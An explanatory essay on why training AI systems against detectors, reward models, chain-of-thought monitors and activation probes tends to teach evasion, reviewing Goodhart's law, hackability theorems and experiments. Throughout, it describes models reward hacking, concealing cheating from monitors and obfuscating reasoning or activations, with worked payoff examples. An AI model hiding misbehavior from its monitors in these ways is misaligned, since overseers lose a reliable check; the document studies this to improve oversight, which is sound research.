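# Why AI safety subfields kept relearning that training against a detector teaches evasion

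## The lesson, the subfields that learned it, and the explanations on offer

In AI safety, a detector is any measure that flags unwanted behavior in an AI system. Some detectors are classifiers that flag toxic language in a chatbot's answers. Developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then use it to score another model during training. It acts as a detector when it gives a bad answer a low score. Monitors examine a model's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act), or its internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes while producing an answer). A probe is a small classifier that examines only the activations.

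Developers can keep a detector out of training and use it to check the model afterwards, in which case it is a held-out detector. Or they can train against the detector by putting its score into the training signal, so that the model loses reward each time the detector flags it. Training against a detector is appealing because the detector already exists and costs little to run, while careful human judgement is expensive.

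Training against a detector changes the model in whatever way reduces flags. The model can stop the unwanted behavior, or it can evade the detector by continuing the behavior in a form the detector misses. Flags fall toward zero in both cases, so the detector used in training can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a held-out detector or people who check the behavior directly.

Over about twenty years, researchers in at least four subfields have encountered evasion, sometimes without knowing that others already had. The detector-evasion lesson is the general claim that training against a detector tends to produce evasion, which makes the detector unreliable as a check. It is unclear whether the lesson really failed to carry over from one subfield to the next and, if it did, why.

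### Why the result can go either way

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label the examples from which language models learned. Their scheme gives a truthful answer a reward of 1, a lie that the detector catches −1, and a lie that it misses 2. The undetected lie earns the most because they assume that ordinary raters prefer the lie when nobody tells them it is one.

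Suppose the detector catches a share p of all lies. The average lie then earns 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, which is less than the truth earns when p exceeds one third. So even a mediocre detector makes honesty more rewarding than lying for a model whose lies are typical. But a lie that the detector misses still earns the most. If a model happens on a kind of lie that the detector reliably misses, it earns 2 every time, and training will reinforce that kind of lie.

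The result of training therefore depends on whether the model finds lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave identified three factors that matter: how much the model explores during training, how accurate the detector is, and how heavily training penalizes the model for straying from its starting point. A model is unlikely to find such lies if it explores little, faces a detector that misses few of them, and stays close to an honest starting point.

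### Generative adversarial networks, where fooling the detector is the aim

The simplest case of training against a detector comes from image generation, where engineers do it on purpose. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) paired two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a picture, such as a handwritten digit. The discriminator estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data rather than from the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to better tell real pictures from fake ones and adjusting the generator to make the discriminator err. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

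They also worked out where the contest ends. For any picture x, let r(x) be how common it is among real pictures and g(x) how common it is among the generator's. The best possible discriminator gives x a probability of r(x) / (r(x) + g(x)) of being real, so a picture three times as common among the real ones as among the fakes gets 3/4. The generator does best when g equals r for every picture. The formula then gives 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator can only guess and would be worthless as a check on that generator. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that the discriminator has a role only during training. Afterward, engineers generate pictures with the generator alone.

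This isn't a problem for fake digits, because the engineers want them to pass for real ones. But a perfect counterfeit banknote is still a counterfeit, and detectors in AI safety are closer to that case. A lie detector picks up some trace that usually accompanies lying, and a model can stop producing that trace while still lying.

The example also gives some reason for hope. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that returns to its best after every change in the generator. Against such a discriminator, the generator can keep passing its output off as real only by matching the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator for too long while the discriminator stays fixed, because the generator may then turn many different noise inputs into the same picture. A detector that keeps learning may therefore teach something quite different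 from one that stays fixed.

### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation for evasion is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Charles Goodhart was a monetary economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when most countries had begun to set targets for their money supply. According to *Big data*, an essay from the British think tank Radix UK, he noticed that whichever measure of money a country chose, its relationship to GDP soon broke down. He made the point in Sydney in 1975, in what he later described to the essay's writer as "a throwaway line in a speech". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original formulation, that a statistical pattern is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

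The version that most people quote is later and comes from another discipline. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* quotes this sentence. Strathern's paper cites a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin that has nearly the same phrase.

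Goodhart's law was itself rediscovered. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had put forward versions of a similar idea about social indicators as early as 1969. The economist Robert Lucas published a closely related critique in 1976, but Goodhart did not know when he was in Sydney that Lucas was working on it. According to Radix UK, economists credited Lucas, while students of social policy adopted Goodhart's version.

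Manheim and Garrabrant complain that people have stretched the term until its meaning is unclear. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, the measurable stand-in for that goal, to collapse. They separate four mechanisms, only one of which involves an agent with goals of its own. People who work on reward models call pushing a proxy too far "overoptimization". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this as the regime in which more proxy reward means less true reward.

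The detector-evasion lesson is narrower than Goodhart's law, which predicts that a measure will lose its connection with the goal. The lesson is that the unwanted behavior continues after the detector stops flagging it, so developers lose their warning just when they think they have fixed the problem.

### The subfields in order of date

- Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies them: by the account of Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, spam researchers described the first ones against learned filters in 2004 and image researchers met them in deep networks around 2014, and then Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten methods for detecting them by means of adaptive attacks, which are tests designed with knowledge of the defense.
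- For reward models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality, as scored by a larger reward model standing in for people, first rose and then fell as they optimized language models against smaller ones.
- Monitors of reasoning text followed in March 2025, when OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a model penalized for what it wrote in its chain of thought cheated less, but that the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.
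- With probes on activations, Cundy and Gleave obtained honest models under some conditions and evasive ones under others in May 2025, and in September 2026 researchers in Zurich and Tübingen found, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), that models quickly evaded fixed probes, whereas probes that kept updating during training improved the models' behavior.

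Researchers who work on monitors use "obfuscation" for reasoning or internal states that no longer reveal misbehavior to the monitor, and "monitorability" for how well someone can judge a model's behavior from the monitor's input.

The four entries do not obviously describe one phenomenon. In the work on adversarial examples, an outside attacker searches, and the model under attack need not change. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and attributed the decline mostly to answers drifting away from the kind the reward model was trained on. A researcher who knew one of these results well could reasonably have been unsure whether it applied to the next.

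### Three ways a lesson can fail to transfer

Sometimes researchers relearn the lesson because they have not heard of it. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples published in two years, and they object that this newer work dated the field to 2014 and was "re-discovering well-known phenomena" from older security research. The older field had held a workshop on the subject at a leading machine-learning conference in 2007. Biggio and Roli come from that field and had an interest in showing that it came first, but the dates are documented.

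In other cases people know the lesson but do not see that it applies to their own work. The ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner tested came from seven papers, all published within about a year. The inventors knew that small changes to an input can fool a classifier, because they built their detectors to solve that problem, but the detectors could be fooled too. Carlini and Wagner write that such work assumed adversarial examples differ intrinsically from natural images. Anyone who assumed this had a reason to think that a detector would not share the weakness of the classifier it protected.

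Other people see that the lesson applies but don't follow it. Cundy and Gleave wrote that it "seems unwise to apply optimization pressure against monitoring metrics", but predicted that developers would probably adopt procedures like theirs to cut costs. They noted that some developers were already building monitors into training. A good literature survey would fix the first kind of failure but not this one.

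Some cases are hard to classify. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using probes as the reward for training a model to make accurate factual claims, and it cites Gao and colleagues on reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. This could mean that the researchers went ahead despite the lesson, or that they considered the danger and judged that their set-up avoided it, in which case there is no failure to explain.

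### The explanations and their rivals

Under four of the explanations, the lesson was sound but something stopped it from spreading. Of the two rival explanations, one is that the lesson did spread but people ignored it, and the other is that there was less to the lesson than the slogan suggests.

| Explanation | What one would expect to observe if it were true |
|---|---|
| Separate vocabularies | Papers use different words for the same set-up, and researchers make the connection soon after someone supplies a common term |
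| Separate communities | Few citations and few co-authors cross from one subfield to another, even where the words match |
| Rewards for novelty | Reviewers mark down work that presents itself as an old result in a new setting, and authors play down their predecessors |
| Difficulty of seeing a shared structure | People who understand one case fail to apply it to another that looks different, until someone prompts them to compare the two |
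| Rival: known but not acted on | Researchers and companies cite the lesson or warn about it, and train against detectors anyway |
| Rival: less general than its slogan | Under conditions that one can state in advance, training against a detector improves behavior and leaves a working check |

Several of these predictions overlap. Separate vocabularies and separate communities would both lead to few citations between subfields, so we can't use a low count to distinguish them. People who work in two subfields are more informative, because they should make the connection easily if the obstacle was a lack of contact, but still be confused if it was the vocabulary.

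One fact counts against strong forms of both explanations. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI treated discriminators and reward models as two instances of one problem, tied both to Goodhart's law, and called adversarial robustness a closely related field. The connection was therefore in print more than two years before OpenAI published its experiment on reasoning text, though it is harder to know how many people took it in.

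The second rival explanation has direct experimental support. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared two ways of training a model to be less toxic and found that training on preferences between answers kept toxicity detectable, while training on example answers did not. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its result as evidence against the categorical rule that interpretability signals should never enter training. It attributes that rule to Zvi Mowshowitz, who coined the phrase "the most forbidden technique". In both papers, however, some of the favorable results come from new probes that the researchers fitted after training, so a developer who kept relying on the original probe could still be badly misled.

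## Theory: whether the three results are one result

Adversarial examples, overoptimization and obfuscation have three parts in common: a property someone cares about, such as whether an answer is honest; a detector whose score tracks that property imperfectly; and an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for better scores. The optimizer has access only to the score, not the property. Wherever the score fails to track the property, the optimizer can improve the score without improving the property.

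In the work on adversarial examples, the property is what a picture really shows, the detector is a classifier or an add-on that rejects altered pictures, and the optimizer is an attacker who adjusts the picture. With reward models, the property is how highly people would rate an answer, the detector is the reward model, and the optimizer is the training process. With monitors, the property is whether the model is misbehaving, the detector is a monitor that checks the model's reasoning or activations, and the optimizer is again the training process.

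Most people would accept that the schema fits all three results, but it also fits a student cramming for an exam, so the fit is weak evidence that they are one result. If they are one result in any useful sense, someone who knows only the schema should be able to predict what will happen in a new setting.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely responses to a task, and 100 of them are misbehavior. The detector flags 90 of those 100 and, in the best case, none of the 900 honest responses. Training then removes everything the detector flags. Of the 910 responses that remain, 10 are misbehavior, so the rate of misbehavior has fallen from 10% to about 1.1%. By most standards the training worked, but the detector, which caught 90% of misbehavior before training, now catches none of what remains.

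The task itself can favor misbehavior, as when a coding task rewards passing tests and cheating is the easiest way to pass. If each misbehavior has 50 times the weight of each honest behavior, then before training against the detector, misbehavior has a total weight of 5,000 against 900 for honest behavior, and makes up 85% of what the model does. After training, the 10 misbehaviors that the detector misses have a weight of 500 against the same 900, so misbehavior still makes up 36% of what the model does, and the detector again catches none of it.

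Both cases use the same detector, and its final reading is zero in both. The difference between 1.1% and 36% comes from the task's reward, so it can't be seen in the flags or in the detector's excellent record on the original behaviors. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) therefore distinguishes a monitor's robustness under optimization from how well it works by default.

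The 10 missed behaviors in this example were there from the start, and training only removed their competitors. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares penalties in training to natural selection, but notes that mutation is blind, whereas gradient-based training moves a model toward whatever raises its reward. In real training, a penalty can therefore create new behaviors that the monitor misses, as well as favor those that already exist.

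The first calculation is exactly right for one procedure, in which a developer leaves the model unchanged and draws responses from it until one passes the detector. The chance that this response is honest is then 900 out of 910. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses this kind of resampling to argue that Goodhart's law does not apply to every method of optimization. It recommends using detectors to validate models and calls training against them "doomed". "Doomed" is too strong as a general rule, since training in the example cuts misbehavior even when the task rewards it heavily, although in both cases the detector no longer works as a check afterward.

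### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The three subfields' results do not all fall under the same one.

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but less good than their height suggests, because selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happens to be high. If ability and noise vary equally, a candidate who scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points above average in ability. Halving the score's distance from the average corrects for this. The regressional effect is disappointing but harmless, because selecting harder still yields better candidates.

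Extremal effects arise when optimization pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can tolerate. Calibrating such a gauge in ordinary weather would not reveal this error. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt.

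In the causal kind of Goodhart's law, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

The adversarial kind requires another agent with different goals. One version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator adds an incentive, and the agent's new goal becomes its old goal plus the regulator's metric. Developers who train against a monitor do almost exactly this when they add the monitor's score to the task reward.

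Adversarial examples belong to the adversarial kind, but the attacker exploits an extremal effect by altering the picture so that it falls in a region where the classifier's learned relationship fails. Overoptimization is mostly regressional and extremal. Gao and colleagues also considered a causal effect, in which longer answers are usually better because they contain more information, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimization then produces long answers that are no better. They expected this effect to look much like the regressional one in their data. They also warned that their fitted curves might break down once models could manipulate a reward model on purpose.

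Obfuscation is harder to classify. If the model under training counts as an agent with goals, obfuscation is a cobra effect. If training is the developer's tool, the developer is more like the teacher who alters the grades, except that the developer does so unknowingly. A probe can also stop working because the model's activations have drifted for unrelated reasons, and that case would be extremal.

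The classification matters because the remedies differ. A statistical correction deals with regressional effects, and stopping early can avoid extremal ones. Neither remedy helps much against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

How badly a proxy can fail also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. When the gaps have a long-tailed distribution, optimization tends to find the very large ones and can make things worse. The 10 missed behaviors in the worked example, each with 50 times the reward, are a crude version of such a tail.

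*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) builds a general argument on results like these. Developers cannot state exactly what they want, and training does not exactly achieve what they state, so there is always a gap between what they want and what they get, and nobody knows its shape. The paper argues that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, that no one can locate the breaking point beforehand, and that optimization should therefore be limited. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is less useful for predicting the outcome of a particular training run, which may stop well short of the breaking point even if no one knows where that point is.

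### When a proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether any proxy is guaranteed to be safe. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable, and a switch that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

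Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms that scores higher on it never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on it and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

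The conditions are much stricter if the robot can randomize freely. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. To see roughly why, suppose the proxy scores policy A above policy B although both are equally good. A very slight change can make B better than A (or, if B can't get any better, make A worse than B). The change is too small to close the gap in proxy score, so A still scores higher despite being worse. An unhackable proxy must therefore give equally good policies the same score, and a similar argument rules out the other kinds of disagreement.

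This proof needs the tiny adjustments, which may not be available when there is only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues found that in the finite case there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this second theorem. If each policy is plotted by how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line, which is a stronger condition than having two different policies on the list.

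The worked example illustrates both theorems. If a model must settle on one of the 1,000 behaviors, the detector is unhackable, because it flags only misbehavior, so switching from a flagged behavior to an unflagged one never replaces honesty with dishonesty. But if the model can mix behaviors, it might be honest half the time and commit flagged misbehavior the other half. Switching entirely to one of the 10 misbehaviors that the detector misses would then cut its flag rate from 50% to zero while eliminating all of its honest behavior.

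Language models ordinarily pick their words at random according to learned probabilities, so they are closer to the case with free randomization, and it is very unlikely that any detector is unhackable for them. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, because their definition ignores whether training would ever find the bad policy. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but do well on the true objective, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they call unlikely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is "clearly too restrictive", since almost every proxy that people use fails it. The theorem therefore rules out a blanket guarantee of safety for all three subfields, but it doesn't predict which training runs will end in evasion.

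### Why detecting tampering is nearly as hard as resisting it

Researchers who could not make classifiers resist adversarial examples hoped it would at least be easier to spot altered inputs and refuse to classify them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that it is not much easier. Suppose a detector labels the original picture correctly and, for every alteration up to some size ε, either gives the right label or refuses. Tramèr showed how to turn this detector into a classifier that never refuses and is right about every alteration up to size ε/2.

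The new classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. When the input is an original picture altered by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds is within ε/2 of the altered picture and therefore within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, so a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

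The search is far too slow for anyone to use, but it helps test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, one detector's reported accuracy of 75% against alterations of size 2.9 would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. None of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and later work broke many of the detectors.

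Slow classifiers could in principle be easier to make robust than fast ones, in which case the 12 claims would be less suspicious. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because a lack of training data seemed to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power did, and the construction needs no extra data. Defenses with mathematical guarantees, whose results nobody can overstate, also give some support to this view. At the time, the best detector of this type had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at a given size of alteration, and the best classifier had 39% at half that size.

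In AI monitoring, the closest counterpart to Tramèr's detector is a second monitor that detects attempts to fool the first. Tramèr's result suggests that such a monitor will not be much easier to build than a first monitor that nobody can fool. But the proof does not carry over as it stands. It needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that two steps never lead farther from the start than their combined length, and Tramèr notes that even the usual measure for stickers on pictures fails this requirement. For reasoning text, there is no agreed distance within which every rewording leaves the underlying conduct the same. The theorem also concerns a detector facing altered inputs and does not cover a model whose weights change under training.

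### Where the settings differ

| Setting | What changes | Who searches | What the search can use | Does the wanted behavior score well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | An input | An outside attacker | Often the detector's gradient, sometimes only its output | No, because the attacker wants an error |
| Overoptimization | The model's answers | Training, or selection among many answers | The score | Usually, at least at first |
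| Monitors of reasoning text | The reasoning and the actions | Training | The score | Only if the model can do the task honestly |
| Probes on activations | The text and the internal states | Training | The gradient or the score, as the developer chooses | Only if the model can do the task honestly |

A detector's gradient measures how much its score would change with a tiny change in each quantity it depends on. An optimizer can use the gradient to find which changes lower the score, but if it has only the score, it has to try changes and keep those that work. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes two ways of training against a probe that are often conflated. A developer can differentiate through the probe, which in the post's words gives "strong gradient signals on how to break it", or can add the probe's score to the reward without doing so.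 The generator in a generative adversarial network has the discriminator's gradient, and so do many attackers who craft adversarial examples. Evidence from those settings is therefore of little use for predicting how quickly a model will evade a detector when it has only the score.

Whether a model does better by being honest is at least as important. The attacker in a standard attack on a classifier has no honest option, because it succeeds only when the classifier errs, but a model in training often has one. Hochberg worked out when the model will choose it. In his analysis, an AI agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task, and the developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor catches cheating. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, or cheat in a concealed way that takes a little more effort and that the monitor catches less often.

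Suppose, for illustration, that honest work reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, cheating reduces it by 0.05, and concealing the cheating reduces it by another 0.05. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. Before the penalty, open cheating earns 0.95 on average and honest work at most 0.9, so the agent cheats on every task. Under the penalty, open cheating earns 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.8. Honest work still earns 0.9 on tasks the agent is sure it can do, so the penalty makes it work honestly on those. But honest work earns nothing on a task that has no solution. If the agent thinks the chance of a task having no solution is above about 11%, it expects to earn more from concealed cheating. To stop concealed cheating on tasks that can't be solved, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it.

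So within a single training run, the same monitor and penalty teach the agent honesty on some tasks and concealment on others. Hochberg also considers a larger penalty, which increases the advantage of concealed over open cheating and eliminates concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than honest work. Two other changes work better in Hochberg's model. If the developer repairs the test so that cheating earns nothing, detected or not, concealment has no advantage. If the developer rewards the agent for correctly reporting that a task has no solution, the agent gains an honest option where it had none, though someone then has to check for false reports. The model's thresholds are not forecasts, because nobody has yet measured the costs and detection rates they depend on in a real language model.

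*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a related rule for reasoning text that classifies rewards as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. In one example, the model must keep track of coin flips. A length penalty conflicts with this task because the model needs to write the steps down, and the model responds with abbreviations that no longer show unambiguously what it is working out. The reasoning becomes hard to monitor even though no misbehavior detector is involved, because the two rewards favor conflicting changes to the same text.

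Some obfuscation doesn't fit the common schema. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examined training in which the monitor sees only a model's final output, which OpenAI had proposed as a way to keep reasoning readable. The reasoning could still become misleading in two ways. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. And since each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The optimizer doesn't exploit an error in a detector's reading of the reasoning in either case, because no detector reads it. Someone who had learned from adversarial examples to keep the detector away from the optimizer would have thought this arrangement safe.

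### The policy-gradient argument

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, whose authors include Cundy and Gleave, distinguishes two ways a model can deceive without triggering a probe. With *obfuscated activations*, the text is deceptive and the internal states have changed so that the probe no longer fires. With an *obfuscated policy*, the text itself has changed, typically by including a justification for the cheating, and the probe doesn't fire on the new text. The paper argues from the difference between a gradient and a score that, under policy-gradient training, the usual family of methods for reinforcement learning with language models, the probe's penalty gives the model an incentive only for obfuscated policies.

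The reason is visible in the mathematics. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and R(y) the reward for it, including the probe's penalty. The expected reward is the sum of p(y) × R(y) over all possible texts. A small change in the model's weights can alter this sum in two ways:

change in expected reward = Σ R(y) × (change in p(y)) + Σ p(y) × (change in R(y))

The weights affect p(y) because they determine what the model tends to write. They also affect R(y) because the probe reads activations, which can change even when the text stays the same. Policy-gradient methods follow only the sum that contains changes in p(y). They sample some texts, treat each text's reward as a fixed number, and make the texts with high rewards more likely. They omit the other sum, which would move the weights toward producing the same deceptive text with activations that trigger the probe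 less. A developer who differentiates through the probe includes that sum as well.

*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the practical importance of this. It argues that reinforcement learning exists for problems where no useful gradient is available, and still finds good solutions. Training will reinforce any lie that the probe misses, along with the internal states that led to it. Even a probe that missed only one lie in every 10,000 samples would not be safe, because a run of a million samples would include about 100 such lies. The post also criticizes the paper's experiments for using too little training to show the problem.

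Commenters replied that the post confuses a model's behavior with its internal states. One pointed out that rotating the directions in which a network stores its features, and undoing the rotation wherever the network reads them, changes none of its outputs, so the same behavior is compatible with very different activations. The penalty encourages the model to produce texts on which the probe's score is low, but it does not encourage activations that lower the score on any given text.

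I think both sides are right about different questions, and the formula supports the commenters on theirs. But the critic's point matters more to anybody who wants an honest model, because an undetected lie is bad however it escapes detection. The distinction mainly affects which checks remain. If the evasion happens in the text, a person or another monitor that reads the text has some chance of noticing it.

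The argument also covers only the incentive that the penalty creates, and activations can change without any incentive. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that they drifted during reinforcement learning with or without a penalty, and such drift can accidentally make a probe miss what it was trained to detect. Nor does the argument cover what happens outside a training run. If a developer trains 20 models and releases the one with the fewest flags, that choice can favor a model whose activations happen to evade the probe, because the models differ in their activations as well as their texts. This selection involves no gradient. Hochberg makes the general point that choosing which version to release is a form of selection.

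### Which predictions carry over

The prediction that transfers best is that once an optimizer has driven a detector's flags down to nearly zero, the detector misses whatever misbehavior remains, and its earlier accuracy doesn't show how much is left. This holds for an attacker's images, the answers a reward model scores highest, and a model's reasoning. It doesn't depend on gradients or on whether anyone intended to deceive. A researcher who understood it in one subfield could have applied it in the others without running an experiment.

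A second detector can restore the check, but only if it fails on different cases. In the worked example, 10 misbehaviors survive. A held-out detector that catches half of all misbehavior, regardless of what the first detector catches, will flag about 5 of them. If it misses the same cases as the first, it will flag none. Hochberg expresses the expected difference between two such monitors as the share of concealed cheating multiplied by the difference in how often they catch it. A difference of zero can therefore mean either that there is no concealed cheating or that both monitors are equally bad at catching it.

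The prediction that misbehavior will continue does not transfer in the same way from attacks on classifiers to training against a detector. Attackers who defeat classifiers set out to cause an error and often have the gradient to help them find one. A model that sees only a score and has an honest way to earn its reward may well find that way first. The fact that classifiers had always fallen to determined attackers was therefore not enough reason to expect evasion in every such case, because those attacks took place in a setting with no honest option.

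The numbers also don't transfer. Gao and colleagues' curves describe how fast quality declined for their reward models and weak policies, and the schema doesn't determine that rate for a monitor of reasoning text. Tramèr's factor of two depends on a measure of distance that text lacks. Even the advice to train on the score instead of the gradient is limited to some detectors. It has a sound mathematical basis for probes on activations, but no counterpart for a monitor that reads only text, because text is what policy-gradient training changes.

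## Controlled experiments: when training against a detector teaches evasion

Developers rarely have an independent measure that distinguishes honesty from evasion, because if they had one, they would usually have trained on it. Experimenters get one by simplifying the problem, for instance by choosing tasks where a short program can detect the most common form of cheating. Their results are therefore clearer than what a developer would see, but they come from simpler problems.

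### Settings with no honest option

Carlini and Wagner knew what each picture really showed, so they could tell exactly when a detector had failed. They used pictures of handwritten digits and small color photographs to test the ten detectors against three attackers. One attacker did not know that a detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew how its makers had trained it but had no copy of it.

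Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against the attacker unaware of them. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on the simpler pictures. Two of the detectors caught at least 98% of the digits altered by the unaware attacker but none of those altered by the informed attacker. The informed attacker's changes were only 10–13% larger than those needed when there was no detector. A detector's detection rate therefore depends on the attacker, as researchers had to point out again when they re-tested published defenses in 2020 and 2025.

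With no honest option open to the attacker, these results can't show how often training would end in evasion.

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 against detectors of AI-written text, like those schools use on essays. They trained the model to prefer whichever of two passages a detector rated as more human. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random machine-written passage as more machine-like than a random human one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Training against a detector from OpenAI lowered the detector's score from 0.84 to 0.63, while the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

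Nicks and colleagues also tested detectors they had not trained against. A smaller relative of OpenAI's detector fell from 0.78 to 0.55, and a commercial product built on a similar model fell from 0.99 to 0.69. DetectGPT, which works on a different principle, stayed at 0.81. These results are roughly what the theory predicts for held-out detectors.

The same experiments suggest that a developer can't tell which detectors will fail together by looking at how they work. Training against a simple statistical detector lowered the score of OpenAI's detector to 0.58, further than training against OpenAI's detector itself had, even though the two detectors work quite differently.

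Any passage a language model writes is machine-written, however it reads, so the model in this experiment could improve its score only by evading the detector. Nicks and colleagues compare their method to one round of generator training in a generative adversarial network. The result is good evidence of how easily a model can be trained to exploit a detector's errors when it has no other way to improve its score.

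### How far the optimization goes

A language model trained against a reward model can score well by writing better answers, and at first this is mostly how its score rises. Gao and colleagues measured how long this lasts. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

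They compared two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the language model stays as it is, writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The gold reward R followed a different formula in each case:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. R is zero for the original model, and one unit of R is one standard deviation of the gold reward. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method.

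The expression in brackets is the quality gained per unit of distance. For best-of-n sampling, it starts at α and drops by β with each unit of d. For reinforcement learning, it equals α when d is 1 and drops by β each time d grows by a factor of about 2.7, so the gain shrinks more slowly. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where quality would rise infinitely fast.

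Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under best-of-n sampling, the peak comes at d = α/2β, halfway to the point where the gain returns to zero. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, quality peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Reaching that peak requires picking the best of about 1,400 answers, while losing the whole gain would require picking the best of about 200 billion. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes earlier, about 37% of the way to the point of zero gain.

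Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, so they tested its predictions as well as its fit to existing data. They found that larger reward models gave better results. They were surprised that a larger language model did not overoptimize faster. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

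The reward model's own score keeps rising while the gold reward falls, so a developer can't use it to tell when the gold reward has peaked. This result supports the lesson that training against a detector teaches evasion. But training against this detector improved answers for a long stretch before the peak, and a developer who stopped in time would have kept the improvement.

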